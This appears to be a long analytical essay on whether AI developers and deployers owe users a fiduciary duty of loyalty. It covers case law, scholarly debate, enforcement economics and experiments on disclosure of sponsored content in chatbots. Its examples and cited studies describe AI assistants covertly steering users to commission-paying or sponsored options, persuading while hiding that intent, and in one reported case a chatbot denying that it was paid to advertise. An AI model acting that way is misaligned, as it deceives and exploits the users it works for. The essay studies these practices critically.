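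A fiduciary who breaks the no-profit rule must disclose the gain and pay it over, a remedy called an account of profits. Suppose both Lisbon flights cost 380 euros, and only one airline pays the booking site its 38-euro commission. If the assistant recommends that airline, the traveller loses nothing, so she could not claim compensation. But if the site is a fiduciary and she did not agree to the commission, it still owes her 38 euros. In the original example, where the other flight costs 200 euros, compensation would be worth more to her because she lost 180 euros and the site gained only 38.

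The UK Supreme Court reconsidered the rule in *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025). Three men who had worked in positions of trust for a group of companies had taken a business opportunity that they were supposed to secure for their employers. They made a profit of $179 million, according to Taylor Wessing's note on the case (2025). The courts let them keep 25% as an allowance for their work and skill, which left about $134 million to pay.

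The men asked the court to add a "but for" test, which would let a fiduciary keep a profit she could have made without a breach. All seven justices dismissed the appeal. Lord Briggs, who wrote the leading judgment, explained that the profit belongs to the principal from the moment the fiduciary makes it. The rule is meant to deter disloyalty, and it does so because the obligation to pay is inevitable. A fiduciary who could argue about what might have happened otherwise would have more reason to risk a breach. Mondaq's *Supreme Court confirms fiduciary must account even for profits* notes that three justices disagreed with this reasoning. Lord Leggatt, for example, thought that some causal link was necessary but that the facts supplied one.

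If the leading judgment applied to the booking site, the site could not keep its commission by showing that the traveller would have bought the 380-euro ticket anyway.

American agency law contains similar prohibitions, and Kolt lists four from the Restatement. An agent may not take a material benefit from a transaction it carries out for the principal, support the other side, compete with the principal, or use her property or confidential information for other purposes. The commission falls under the ban on material benefits. Kolt adds that the duty saves the principal from writing long instructions. The Lisbon traveller never told the assistant to take the cheaper of two equivalent flights, but a loyal agent may not use a gap in its instructions to benefit itself or a third party without her consent.

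### Whether a good deal should be a defence

The strict approach requires a trustee to act solely in the beneficiary's interest. If she buys trust property for herself, American courts have traditionally let the beneficiary cancel the sale, without asking whether the price was fair or the trustee acted honestly. Lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule.

John Langbein, a trust law scholar at Yale, criticised the rule in 2005. He proposed a best-interest standard, under which a trustee could defend a conflicted transaction by proving it was best for the beneficiary. The strict rule can harm the people it is meant to protect, since it discourages a trustee from buying the trust's land even if she would pay more than anyone else. Langbein argued that the rule made sense when courts were bad at establishing facts, but that modern courts can demand documents and question witnesses, and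 trustees must keep records. He also pointed to the many exceptions the law already allows. For instance, company directors can often do business with their own company if the terms are fair.

Melanie Leslie, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, defended the strict rule the same year. She argued that beneficiaries are in a weaker position than shareholders, who can sell their shares and benefit from the scrutiny of markets and independent directors. Many beneficiaries know little about how a trustee manages their money, and they cannot easily leave. The strict rule also prevents fewer good transactions than it seems to, because a trustee can ask the beneficiaries or a court for approval beforehand. With a best-interest defence, the trustee could go ahead without asking and justify the transaction later, using evidence that the trustee largely controls.

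The choice between a sole-interest and a best-interest standard would make a considerable difference to a booking site. Suppose its assistant sells 100 tickets, earning an undisclosed commission of 38 euros on each, and 40 of them were the best choice for the customer. Under a sole-interest standard, the site would have to hand over all 3,800 euros. Under a best-interest standard, it could keep 1,520 euros if it proved exactly which sales were good ones. If it also managed to justify half of the 60 bad sales, it would keep 2,660 euros.

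Langbein's confidence in fact-finding has some basis with AI systems, because a court could have an expert run the same request through the assistant with and without the commission, which is impossible with a human trustee. But the provider holds the logs, the old versions of the model and the system prompts, and a traveller is even less likely than a trust beneficiary to know what happened. Leslie has the better argument on undisclosed commissions. The provider agrees to the commission in advance and can refuse it or ask for consent, so a strict rule places little burden on an honest company.

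The strict rule is harder to apply to a provider's general interest in keeping customers. Almost every provider profits when people keep using its assistant, including when they stay because the assistant is good. A duty of loyalty that prohibited all such profit would make the business impossible. A standard closer to Langbein's, with the burden of proof on the provider, is more workable for this kind of interest.

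Lange, who also accepts that developers will pursue profit, argues that a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if she can. If she cannot, she must neutralise it so that it does not affect her judgement. If that is impossible too, she must stop the conflicted activity.

A booking site could eliminate its conflict by refusing the commission. It might instead neutralise the conflict by separating the people who design the assistant's recommendations from those responsible for commission income. If neither step worked, the site would have to stop recommending flights, although it could still show customers a list sorted by price.

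The requirement to cease is severe for companies that have used engagement measures in training. These measures are hard to separate from the rest of what a model learns, so Lange makes neutralisation conditional on progress in engineering. Read literally, the requirement means that a provider that cannot separate them has to stop optimising its assistant on those measures, however many people enjoy using it.

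### The argument for fiduciary status

Lange argues that many AI developers are fiduciaries already, at least morally. His argument has four steps:

1. The developer exercises discretion over interests that are important to the user.
2. The user is vulnerable to the developer's choices and cannot adequately protect herself.
3. The developer has undertaken to act in the user's interest, expressly or by implication, and she reasonably relies on this.
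4. The developer therefore owes her fiduciary duties.

The undertaking is essential. An employer also has discretion over matters that are important to employees, Lange notes, but is not their fiduciary.

#### Discretion

Lange's examples of important interests include users' mental health, ability to make decisions, time and attention. Developers affect these when they change an assistant's personality or memory, or decide when it should intervene in a conversation. A wasted 180 euros is less serious. Lange's account also covers relationships that develop over a long period, and someone who books two flights a year through the same website may not have such a relationship with its provider. His argument applies more clearly to a general assistant that a person has used for months and given a lot of personal information.

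*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper by Inyoung Cheong and co-authors, questions whether any one company has the relevant discretion. One company may train the model, a second host it and a third build the product, and the user adds her own instructions. When something goes wrong, it can be extremely hard to prove whose decision was responsible. Lange's principle that the duties follow control settles in principle who should owe which duties, but a traveller would still need evidence of who had control, and the companies have that evidence.

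Another objection is that agency law requires the principal to control the agent. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, concludes that courts are unlikely to find an agency relationship between users and providers for this reason. The traveller can tell the assistant where she wants to go, but she cannot direct the company that wrote its system prompt. Greater discretion for the provider strengthens the case for Lange's first premise but weakens the case that the provider is the user's agent.

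This is a strong objection to using agency law, but agency is only one kind of fiduciary relationship, and others do not require the beneficiary to be in control. The child in *Keech*, for example, had no control over his trustee. Lange distinguishes relationships that are fiduciary because they belong to a recognised legal category, such as trusteeship or agency, from those that are fiduciary because of how the parties deal with each other. He puts developers and users in the second group, which does not require the user to be in control.

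#### Vulnerability

A traveller may be unable to see a developer's tests or the flights its assistant passed over. She can still change her settings or stop using the assistant, but doing so would not help her find out whether she has paid too much.

Customers are in much the same position with a car mechanic, however, and the law does not usually treat mechanics as fiduciaries. It relies instead on contracts and rules against deception. A sceptic could say that the same rules are enough for AI. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 2024 it brought cases against several companies over their claims about AI. One company, DoNotPay, had exaggerated the abilities of its "AI lawyer".

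Genasci Smith and colleagues observe that the companies in those cases claimed their AI could do things it could not. The booking assistant does work, and everything it tells the traveller about the 380-euro flight may be true. An unfairness claim might still succeed, since American law defines a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury, and customers cannot avoid steering they do not know about. But the FTC would have to prove injury, whereas the no-profit rule applies even without injury. Genasci Smith and colleagues think it is unclear which practices by AI agents would count as unfair.

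#### The undertaking

Companies rarely promise in writing to put their users first, but Lange argues that they can make this promise implicitly through the design of a product. An assistant built for advice or companionship expresses attention and concern for the user and encourages her to rely on it. He cites legal scholarship that says such an undertaking can bind a company even if the company denies it in its contract. The undertaking is stronger when the product has a sensitive purpose, invites users to disclose a lot about themselves, and is meant for long-term use.

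Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), proposes a similar test, under which courts would look at how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. Marks's cases range from products sold in roles that fiduciaries traditionally fill, such as therapist or adviser, to systems to which users attribute an authority that nobody claimed. The duties extend only to what the system undertook to do, so the provider of a medical chatbot does not take on everything a doctor owes a patient.

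According to Marks, AI differs from earlier technology because the product itself can create the undertaking. Suppose a booking site advertises only "search flights", but its assistant tells a customer "leave it to me, I'll find the best deal for you". A court could treat this as evidence that the site had undertaken to look after her interests, even though no employee wrote the sentence. The site would be responsible because it deployed the assistant.

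Cheong and her co-authors offer examples where an undertaking is harder to find. They see no agency relationship when someone asks ChatGPT to research cheap flights, because the system takes no action that affects anyone else. A traveller who tells Alaska Airlines' own AI agent to book a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for less than $300 is at best a third party dealing with the airline's agent. The agent may serve her well, but its principal is the airline. A booking site that sells many airlines' tickets falls between these cases and a human travel agent, and the answer would probably depend on what the site tells customers about itself.

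Contracts are another obstacle, because courts generally let the parties to an agency relationship change its fiduciary duties by agreement. Cheong and her co-authors expect providers to do this in their terms of service. The same terms can cap damages, send disputes to private arbitration and stop customers from suing as a group. Some professions have duties that no contract can remove. California, for example, requires talent agencies to hold a licence and forbids them from splitting their fees with employers. Most of the fields where AI agents work, such as managing email or creating content, have no such rules.

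Marks argues that standard terms should not be able to remove the duties, because a company could otherwise profit from trust it had deliberately encouraged without accepting responsibility for it. This is a good reason for courts or legislators to limit such terms, but it does not show that courts already do so. A provider that cannot disclaim its duties might respond by making its assistant sound less helpful.

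### Why the duty falls on companies

Genasci Smith and colleagues give two reasons not to make the AI agent itself the fiduciary, although that might seem simpler because the agent chooses the flight. The law treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it, so software cannot owe anyone a duty. Software also has no assets, so a customer who won a case against it would collect nothing.

Cheong and her co-authors add that fiduciary law is designed to influence human motives. An estate agent asked to hide a crack in a house thinks about her licence and the risk that the buyers will sue. A model has no licence to lose, and liability can affect its behaviour only if the company changes the model. Nor could a provider avoid responsibility by arguing that the model, like an employee, had acted outside the scope of its job. Courts decide such cases partly by asking whether the employee was pursuing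 personal purposes, which makes little sense for software. Cheong and her co-authors therefore favour treating everything the system does as the provider's own conduct.

They also doubt that any AI system could be loyal enough to qualify. A legal agent owes undivided loyalty to its principal, but a model has to follow its developer's safety rules and the deployer's instructions as well as the user's. A model that obeyed only the user would help her commit crimes if she asked. But a lawyer who refuses to help a client commit fraud is not being disloyal, because the duty never covered unlawful acts. A safety rule is a problem for loyalty only when its real purpose is to serve the provider's commercial interest. An instruction to favour a sponsoring airline does divide loyalty in the way the law objects to, and a provider can remove it without changing the safety rules.

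Lange, Marks and the Stanford brief all place the duty on companies, but they choose different ones and expect different institutions to impose it.

| Proposal | Who owes the duty | When it applies | How it would come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lange | Whichever company controls the relevant decision | Long-term use of an assistant that invites reliance | The duty is already a moral one, and developers should organise themselves to meet it |
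| Marks | The deployer | When the system's marketing, design and behaviour cultivate trust | Courts can apply existing law case by case |
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | Developers and deployers | When an AI agent acts with authority the user has delegated | Legislation, starting with sectors such as health care and finance |

Suppose the company that trained the model taught it to favour large airlines that paid it to do so, without the booking site's knowledge. Under Marks's proposal, the traveller would bring her claim against the site, which she can at least identify. Lange would hold the developer responsible for the training. Genasci Smith and colleagues would impose the duty on both companies, which gives each a reason to check on the other.

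The Stanford brief also describes what a loyal company would have to do. It would disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and would not steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests. It would use the data it collected only to carry out users' instructions, unless they gave informed consent to other uses. It would also need the user's approval before some high-stakes actions, such as certain financial ones. The rule on data follows the strict tradition, in which a lawyer who trades shares on information from a client breaches her duty even if the client loses nothing. Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the same principle to a company that gathers intelligence about competitors from its users' purchases.

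### Shareholders and the business model

The proposal to make technology companies fiduciaries is older than current AI agents. Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, argued in the 2010s that online platforms such as Facebook should be "information fiduciaries" that owe loyalty to the people whose data they collect. Lina Khan and David Pozen published the best-known critique of his proposal in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2019.

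One of their objections to inferring a duty from an undertaking is that a company's directors already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If directors also owed loyalty to users, they would have to betray either users or shareholders when a change would benefit users but reduce profits. The booking site's directors would face this problem whenever they considered giving up the 38-euro commission.

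A legal duty to users can coexist with directors' duties to shareholders. Directors have to run a company within the law, and shareholders cannot complain that it obeyed a statute that cost them money. Genasci Smith and colleagues point to health care and finance, where companies' duties to patients and clients exist alongside their duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. An investment firm's directors, for example, may not cheat its clients to increase profits for its owners. The conflict between the duties is more serious if the duty to users is vague or rests only on a company's voluntary promise, because directors then have no clear legal reason to put users first.

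Khan and Pozen's objection about business models is harder to answer. They argued that a company that makes its money by collecting data and selling targeted advertising has interests that conflict daily with those of its users. A loyalty duty strict enough to remove that conflict would end the business, so any duty that let the business continue would be weak. They also feared that calling such companies fiduciaries would make them look trustworthy and weaken support for stronger measures, such as privacy laws or breaking up dominant companies.

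Marks accepts that the proposal did not suit platforms. In his view, social networks never had the defined purpose, real delegation or trust that fiduciary law requires, but AI products marketed as advisers and therapists have all three. Lange replies similarly, limiting his account to long-term relationships with assistants and presenting it as a complement to regulation.

These replies are strongest against the claim that fiduciary duties are out of place. A traveller who asks an assistant to choose and buy her ticket has delegated a task, which someone reading posts on Facebook has not done. The replies are weaker against the point about business models. If an assistant's provider earns most of its income from commissions, even a narrow duty would forbid much of that income. The provider would have to charge customers openly, get valid consent or accept lower profits. Human financial advisers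 can make a living from fees instead of commissions, so the duty would not necessarily put AI providers out of business, but it would make some free services unprofitable.

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose keeping the duty narrow by tying it to specific functions. Their model is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the main US law on private pension plans. Under ERISA, a company is a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions, such as managing a plan's assets. An employer that runs its own pension plan must act for the members when it invests their money or decides their claims, but it can act in its own interest when it decides whether to offer a pension at all.

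The booking site would be performing a fiduciary function when it chooses and buys a flight for a traveller, but not when it sets the price of its own service or decides which countries to operate in. Design decisions are harder to classify, because when engineers choose to train an assistant to increase commission income, no customer has delegated anything to it yet. If the duty applied only at the moment of booking, a provider could build its preference into the model beforehand and claim that it had followed the same procedure for everyone. A functional duty would therefore have to cover design decisions that determine how the company later performs the function.

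### Why handing over the gain does not deter

Lord Briggs's account of deterrence assumes that a disloyal fiduciary will have to pay. Trustees manage large sums for people who may eventually check the accounts, but when an AI system steers a user's booking to benefit its provider, the sum is small and the steering is very hard to notice.

Suppose a booking site earns an extra 20 euros each time its assistant steers a customer to a worse flight, and 5% of these cases are discovered. If the site only has to hand over its gain when caught, it pays back an average of 1 euro per sale and keeps 19. Over 100,000 such sales a year, it would expect to keep 1.9 million of the 2 million euros it gained.

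To remove the profit, the payment on discovery must equal the gain divided by the chance of discovery. If that chance is 5%, the payment is 400 euros for each detected sale, or twenty times the gain.

| Chance of discovery | Average cost of handing over the gain | Average profit left per sale | Payment on discovery needed to remove the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 euro | 19 euros | 400 euros |
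| 20% | 4 euros | 16 euros | 100 euros |
| 50% | 10 euros | 10 euros | 40 euros |
| 100% | 20 euros | 0 euros | 20 euros |

An allowance like the one in *Rukhadze* would weaken the remedy further. If a court let the site keep 25% of its gain for its work and skill, the site would still make 5 euros per sale even if every case were discovered.

Other consequences can raise the cost of disloyalty. A court may order a disloyal agent to give up its fees for the period of disloyalty, and customers who read about the case may leave. Compensation can also exceed the agent's gain. In the original Lisbon example, the traveller could claim 180 euros, while the commission was 38 euros. But with a 5% chance of having to pay, the agent's expected cost is only 9 euros, still much less than the commission.

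Private lawsuits would probably produce a discovery rate well below 5%. A customer who suspected steering would have to spend time and money to recover 20 euros, and the terms of service might prevent her from suing jointly with others. Genasci Smith and colleagues reach the same conclusion about private enforcement, because users cannot see the breaches and each one causes little damage. Khan and Pozen had raised a similar doubt about enforcing Balkin's duties. The objection is correct about private enforcement, but it applies to the remedy rather than the duty, and a legislature can also empower a regulator to impose penalties.

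The settlement over Schwab's automated investment service added a penalty to the $52 million of profit and interest, which brought the total to about 3.6 times that amount. If the $52 million was the whole gain, a company that expected to pay at this rate would expect to lose money on the practice only if it thought the chance of being caught was above 28%. A chance that high may be realistic for a large investment firm that regulators inspect, but it seems too high for a company that runs a booking assistant.

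A human salesman may steer one customer and treat the next fairly, but a provider's instruction to its assistant affects thousands of sales. This makes enforcement easier in one respect, because a regulator that finds the instruction can pursue all those sales together. Genasci Smith and colleagues also want Congress to make providers report incidents in which an agent causes financial damage or seriously departs from a user's instructions. If such measures raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 25%, the payment needed to remove the profit would fall from twenty times the gain to four times.

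### The law in 2026

American investment advisers already owe a duty of loyalty when they use algorithms. In 1963 the Supreme Court interpreted the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as treating advisers as fiduciaries. The SEC's staff confirmed in 2017 that registered robo-advisers have the same obligations, and in 2019 the commission restated that an adviser must not put its own interests ahead of a client's. The adviser must eliminate its conflicts or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. The firm owes these duties whether an employee or a program selects the investments.

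In July 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule for brokers and advisers that used predictive analytics or similar technology to influence investors' behaviour. If the technology placed the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and disclosure alone would not have been enough. Financial companies objected that the rule defined the technology so broadly that it could include ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, leaving the older duties in place.

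Outside finance and a few other regulated professions, users of AI agents have much less protection. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI agents, and no general rule required developers and deployers to disclose their conflicts of interest. Most state laws on AI deal with narrow subjects such as deepfakes and political advertising. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with one that focuses on transparency. None of the laws their brief describes gives users of chatbots or AI agents a general right to loyalty.

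The closest proposal in Congress is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner put forward in June 2026. According to the Stanford brief, it was still a discussion draft in August, with uncertain prospects. Under the draft, providers of AI agents would register with the FTC, which would keep a list of those that met basic privacy and security standards. The draft calls a service acting on the user's behalf a "custodial user agent", and would also forbid behaviour that benefits the agent "to the detriment of the user".

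The wording about detriment makes the draft's prohibition weaker than the no-profit rule in *Keech* and *Boardman*. If two flights cost the same and the provider secretly took a commission on one, the traveller would suffer no obvious detriment, and the draft might not apply. Under the no-profit rule, the provider would still have to give up the 38-euro commission. The draft would cover the original Lisbon example, where the traveller pays 180 euros too much, if someone could show that a cheaper equivalent flight was available.

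Marks believes that courts can impose a duty of loyalty on AI providers without waiting for Congress, because they have always identified new fiduciary relationships by looking at the facts. Genasci Smith and colleagues think that the common law is unlikely to impose the duty and that legislation is necessary. They disagree partly because Genasci Smith and colleagues focus on agency law, where the requirement that the principal be in control is an obstacle, while Marks relies on the wider power of courts to recognise relationships of trust. Under his approach, a company that markets an AI therapist or financial adviser is a plausible defendant. A booking site that makes no promise to find the best fare is a much less likely defendant, and its customers would probably need a statute.

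## Disclosure and informed consent

A fiduciary may act despite a conflict of interest, and may keep a commission, if the beneficiary gives informed consent. Disclosure is also the standard remedy outside fiduciary law. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies rely on it. A booking site would have reason to prefer disclosure, since it could keep its 38 euros by adding a sentence to the screen.

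### What valid consent requires

Under the Restatement of Agency, an agent who wants a principal's consent to a conflict must act in good faith, disclose the facts that would reasonably affect her judgement, and otherwise deal fairly with her. Her consent must concern a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. She must also understand the conflict and be free to refuse.

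Suppose the site's terms state, "We may receive commission from our travel partners." This is true but omits most of the material facts. The Lisbon traveller would want to know that the site earns 38 euros on the recommended ticket and nothing on an equivalent one that costs 180 euros less. The existence of the cheaper ticket matters most, but Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users may see neither the options an agent rejected nor its reasons. Their example is Alexa for Shopping, an agent that Amazon introduced in May 2026. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives.

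A provider could often supply the missing facts, because its software has the search results. The site could show the flight it would have recommended if no airline paid commission, which would be easier to use than a full list of fares. It could not do the same for a preference that its model picked up in training and its engineers have not discovered.

A client who is told about a conflict may still not understand its effect. In the dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain argues that it is extraordinarily difficult to estimate how much a conflict has affected someone's advice. A client would need to know how tempting the adviser finds the money and how seriously the adviser takes professional norms. People also tend to underestimate the bias because most of them think of conflicts as deliberate corruption, whereas research suggests that the bias is more often unintentional. Users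 of AI agents have even less information. In flight experiments by Wu and colleagues, models differed widely in how much they favoured sponsors, and a traveller seldom knows which model a website uses.

Users can freely refuse only if they have a real alternative. If all booking sites take commission, a traveller who objects can only search for flights herself, which is the work she wanted to delegate. A site could give her a choice by offering a commission-free search for a small fee. Genasci Smith and colleagues also note that users may let an agent agree to a website's terms without pausing for approval. The agent might then accept a disclosure that its user never sees.

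The provider must still deal fairly with a user who has consented to a conflict of interest. A traveller who accepts that airlines pay a booking site has not agreed to spend 180 euros more on an equivalent flight. Unlike the other conditions, fair dealing depends only on the provider's conduct, so it also protects people who don't read the disclosure.

When an AI system chooses between two flights for a user, she can give valid consent to a commission if the system shows her both flights and the payment attached to each. If it doesn't show her the flight it rejected, she lacks a material fact and can't assess what she is accepting when she clicks "I agree".

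### How much a biased adviser can convey

Even if disclosure worked perfectly, a conflict would still make advice less useful. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed this in 1982 with a model that Cain describes as a fully disclosed conflict of interest. In its simplest form, an adviser knows the true state, θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. He sends a message to a listener, who then chooses an action, a. Their losses are:

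Listener's loss = (a − θ)²

Adviser's loss = (a − θ − b)²

The listener wants her action to match the true state, while the adviser wants her action to exceed the true state by b. Both know b.

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant how much to spend on a hotel. The right amount for her is between 100 and 300 euros a night, but the assistant's objective is best met if she spends 10 euros more than the right amount. Ten euros is a twentieth of the range, so b is 0.05. If she believed exact figures, the assistant would add 10 euros to the right amount. If she learned to subtract 10, it would add 20, and so on, until she could no longer believe any exact figure.

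Rough categories can still be credible, because exaggerating would mean moving up a whole category, and she might then spend too much even for the provider. At the boundary between two categories, the adviser must be indifferent between the actions that the two messages lead to. With these losses, each category therefore has to be 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N categories and the lowest has width x, the widths add up to:

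Nx + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since x must be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1. In the hotel example, this expression equals 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so the assistant can use at most three. It can indicate that the right amount is low (100 to 127 euros), medium (127 to 193) or high (193 to 300). The traveller then spends the midpoint of the range, which is 113, 160 or 247 euros.

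| Bias (b) | Extra spending the assistant favours | Largest number of messages | Typical error in what she spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 euros | 7 | 11 euros |
| 0.05 | 10 euros | 3 | 25 euros |
| 0.1 | 20 euros | 2 | 35 euros |
| 0.25 | 50 euros | 1 | 58 euros |

The last column gives the root mean square error, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight. When b is 0.25, only one message is left. The assistant would send it whatever the truth was, so she learns nothing from it and always spends 200 euros.

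Knowing about the bias lets the traveller spend the right amount on average, but she cannot recover the detail that the assistant can no longer credibly give her. The provider also does worse on average, by its own measure, than it would if it could commit to telling the truth. Both sides could therefore gain from removing the bias, or from letting the assistant choose within limits.

The model assumes that talk is free and that the listener cannot check it, so the limit on messages does not apply to a list of fares that she can verify. Cain adds that Crawford and Sobel did not examine a listener who is unaware of the adviser's incentives. Their model therefore shows the most that disclosure could achieve with unverifiable advice, but not how much better disclosure is than secrecy.

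### Experiments with human advisers

Real listeners do not reason this well. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins. According to Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, 146 students acted as advisers or estimators and judged the value of the cash in six jars. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses (Deck and Tracy, 2021, *Keeping a Clean Reputation*). Advisers with a conflict of interest earned more when the estimators guessed high, and only some estimators learned of this.

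Disclosure made the advice more biased, and the estimators did not discount it enough. Suppose a jar holds $15, and an adviser who would otherwise have suggested $20 suggests $25 once his conflict is public. The estimator is more sceptical and takes off $5 instead of $2, but her guess still rises from $18 to $20, further from the true amount.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore give two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Some advisers exaggerated because they expected listeners to discount their advice, and disclosure made advisers feel morally free to serve themselves because they had warned the listener. The same researchers examined both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

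Listeners have trouble ignoring a number even when they know it is worthless. Cain's dissertation describes a study in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then guessed the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe, and their guesses moved towards the meaningless sum. Disclosure can also increase trust in an adviser, because she may seem unusually honest, or pressure a client who does not want to appear to begrudge the adviser her income.

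Later work supports the finding about advisers better than the claim that listeners end up worse off. Sunita Sah repeated the 2011 research, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, in 2019, and a replication database lists the result as successful. Like the original researchers, Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made listeners discount the advice more or become less accurate. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2012) add that listeners may also discount advice too heavily and so lose good advice.

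Other experiments have been more favourable to disclosure, and some suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce its bad effects. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Patients don't have this clear evidence when their doctor sincerely believes in a sponsor's drug.

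The advisers in most of these studies could not refuse the conflicting payment, according to Carnegie Mellon University. This is an important limitation because a booking site can turn down a commission. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict tended to do so when they would have had to disclose it. A disclosure rule might therefore work by changing how providers behave, even if no customer understood the disclosure.

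Evidence from medicine is mixed. Deck and Tracy cite research which found that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of several kinds of branded and generic drugs. A 2012 federal law had little effect on average payments from drug companies, but the companies paid more money to fewer doctors. Another study found that in states that required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose for those who had accepted more. Public disclosure may discourage people with little to gain while leaving the largest conflicts in place.

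It is uncertain how far the results on advisers apply to software. A language model's recommendations of a sponsor probably do not depend on a moral excuse, but they could still become exaggerated. If labels reduced sales, a company that kept whichever wording sold best might gradually select more persuasive descriptions to make up the difference.

### Labels in chatbots

Advertising in AI products is already a substantial business. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that Google extended ads to its AI-generated search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and that OpenAI's trial of ads in ChatGPT reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within six weeks.

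In *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues studied advertisements inside a chatbot's answers. They recruited 179 people, supposedly to assess the chatbot's personality, and split them into three groups that saw no advertisements, unlabelled ones or labelled ones. Each group had about 60 members, half using GPT-4o and half the older GPT-3.5. Participants wrote stories, planned meals or drafted cover letters, and then used the chatbot as they liked. The software chose products to fit the conversation and a profile it had built of the user. In the labelled version, a small "Sponsored" link appeared at the bottom right of an answer, and clicking it opened an explanation.

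According to an earlier version of the paper, *GenAI Advertising* (2024), 67% to 88% of participants in the groups with advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer realised these were advertising. Some mistook the links for references. Only about half of those who had the label noticed it, and two to four people clicked on it (reports of the number differ). About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertisements instead. One reported that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

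With GPT-4o, people who saw unlabelled advertisements rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful than those who saw none. The labelled version scored lower than the unlabelled one on every quality measured. A company that relied on satisfaction scores would therefore have kept the advertisements and removed the label, even though many participants called the advertising manipulative or intrusive once they understood what was happening and researchers asked them about it directly.

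The study tested only one small label, and a clearer one might have done better. The chatbot also included an advertisement in every answer where one was even remotely relevant, and the study measured opinions more than purchases.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a stronger disclosure with 2,012 regular eBook readers. Each chose a book from a catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". One group saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label beside each of those books.

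| How sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Placed first on a search page, no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Placed first by a chatbot with neutral descriptions, no label | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade, no label | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide its intention | 40.7% | 9.5% |

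The accuracy figures count anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. They may still have had an effect. The labelled and unlabelled groups took part in separate studies about three weeks apart, and the researchers had planned for enough participants to detect a difference of about 10 points. The margins of error are compatible with a reduction of up to about 12 points. Even with a reduction that large, nearly half of the participants would have chosen a sponsored book, far more than when the chatbot described all the books neutrally.

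The chatbots' methods help explain why the label achieved so little. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and often attached warnings to the unsponsored books or described them flatly. The warnings and flat descriptions were the strongest predictors of a sponsored choice, and a label on the sponsored book does not show that the chatbot has undersold the others. The label did not change the chatbots' methods, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

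In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, between 30% and 39% of each group preferred their book to a $1 bonus. The groups did not differ significantly, so the study did not show that participants ended up with worse books. After participants learned the purpose of the experiment, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had faced a persuasive chatbot, including the one with labels. Participants evidently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

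Where an advertisement appears also matters. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 human judgements of answers that differed in the position of the same advertisement, and estimated each position's share of readers' preference, where 25% would mean no preference. Without a label, readers liked advertisements best late in the answer (35%), ahead of after the answer (28%). With a label, the share for late in the answer fell to 25% and the share for after the answer rose to 36%. Labelled advertisements after the answer also scored highest when people rated how likely they were to click, so separating an advertisement from advice need not hurt advertisers, although these ratings measured stated intentions rather than actual clicks.

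Ai and colleagues also found that AI models are poor substitutes for people in such tests. Even the most consistent of eight leading models gave contradictory judgments in about a quarter of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A company that wants to know whether its users understand a label will therefore have to ask them.

### Who does the work

Disclosure costs the provider little and leaves the choice to the user, whereas a ban on commissions would prevent users from choosing a free service funded by them, which some would gladly do. Disclosure can also help people who never read it. If a booking site had to publish its commission on every recommended flight, a journalist could check whether higher commissions led to more recommendations, and a rival could advertise that it took none. Regulators would also find it easier to prove that a published figure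 was false than that a recommendation was disloyal.

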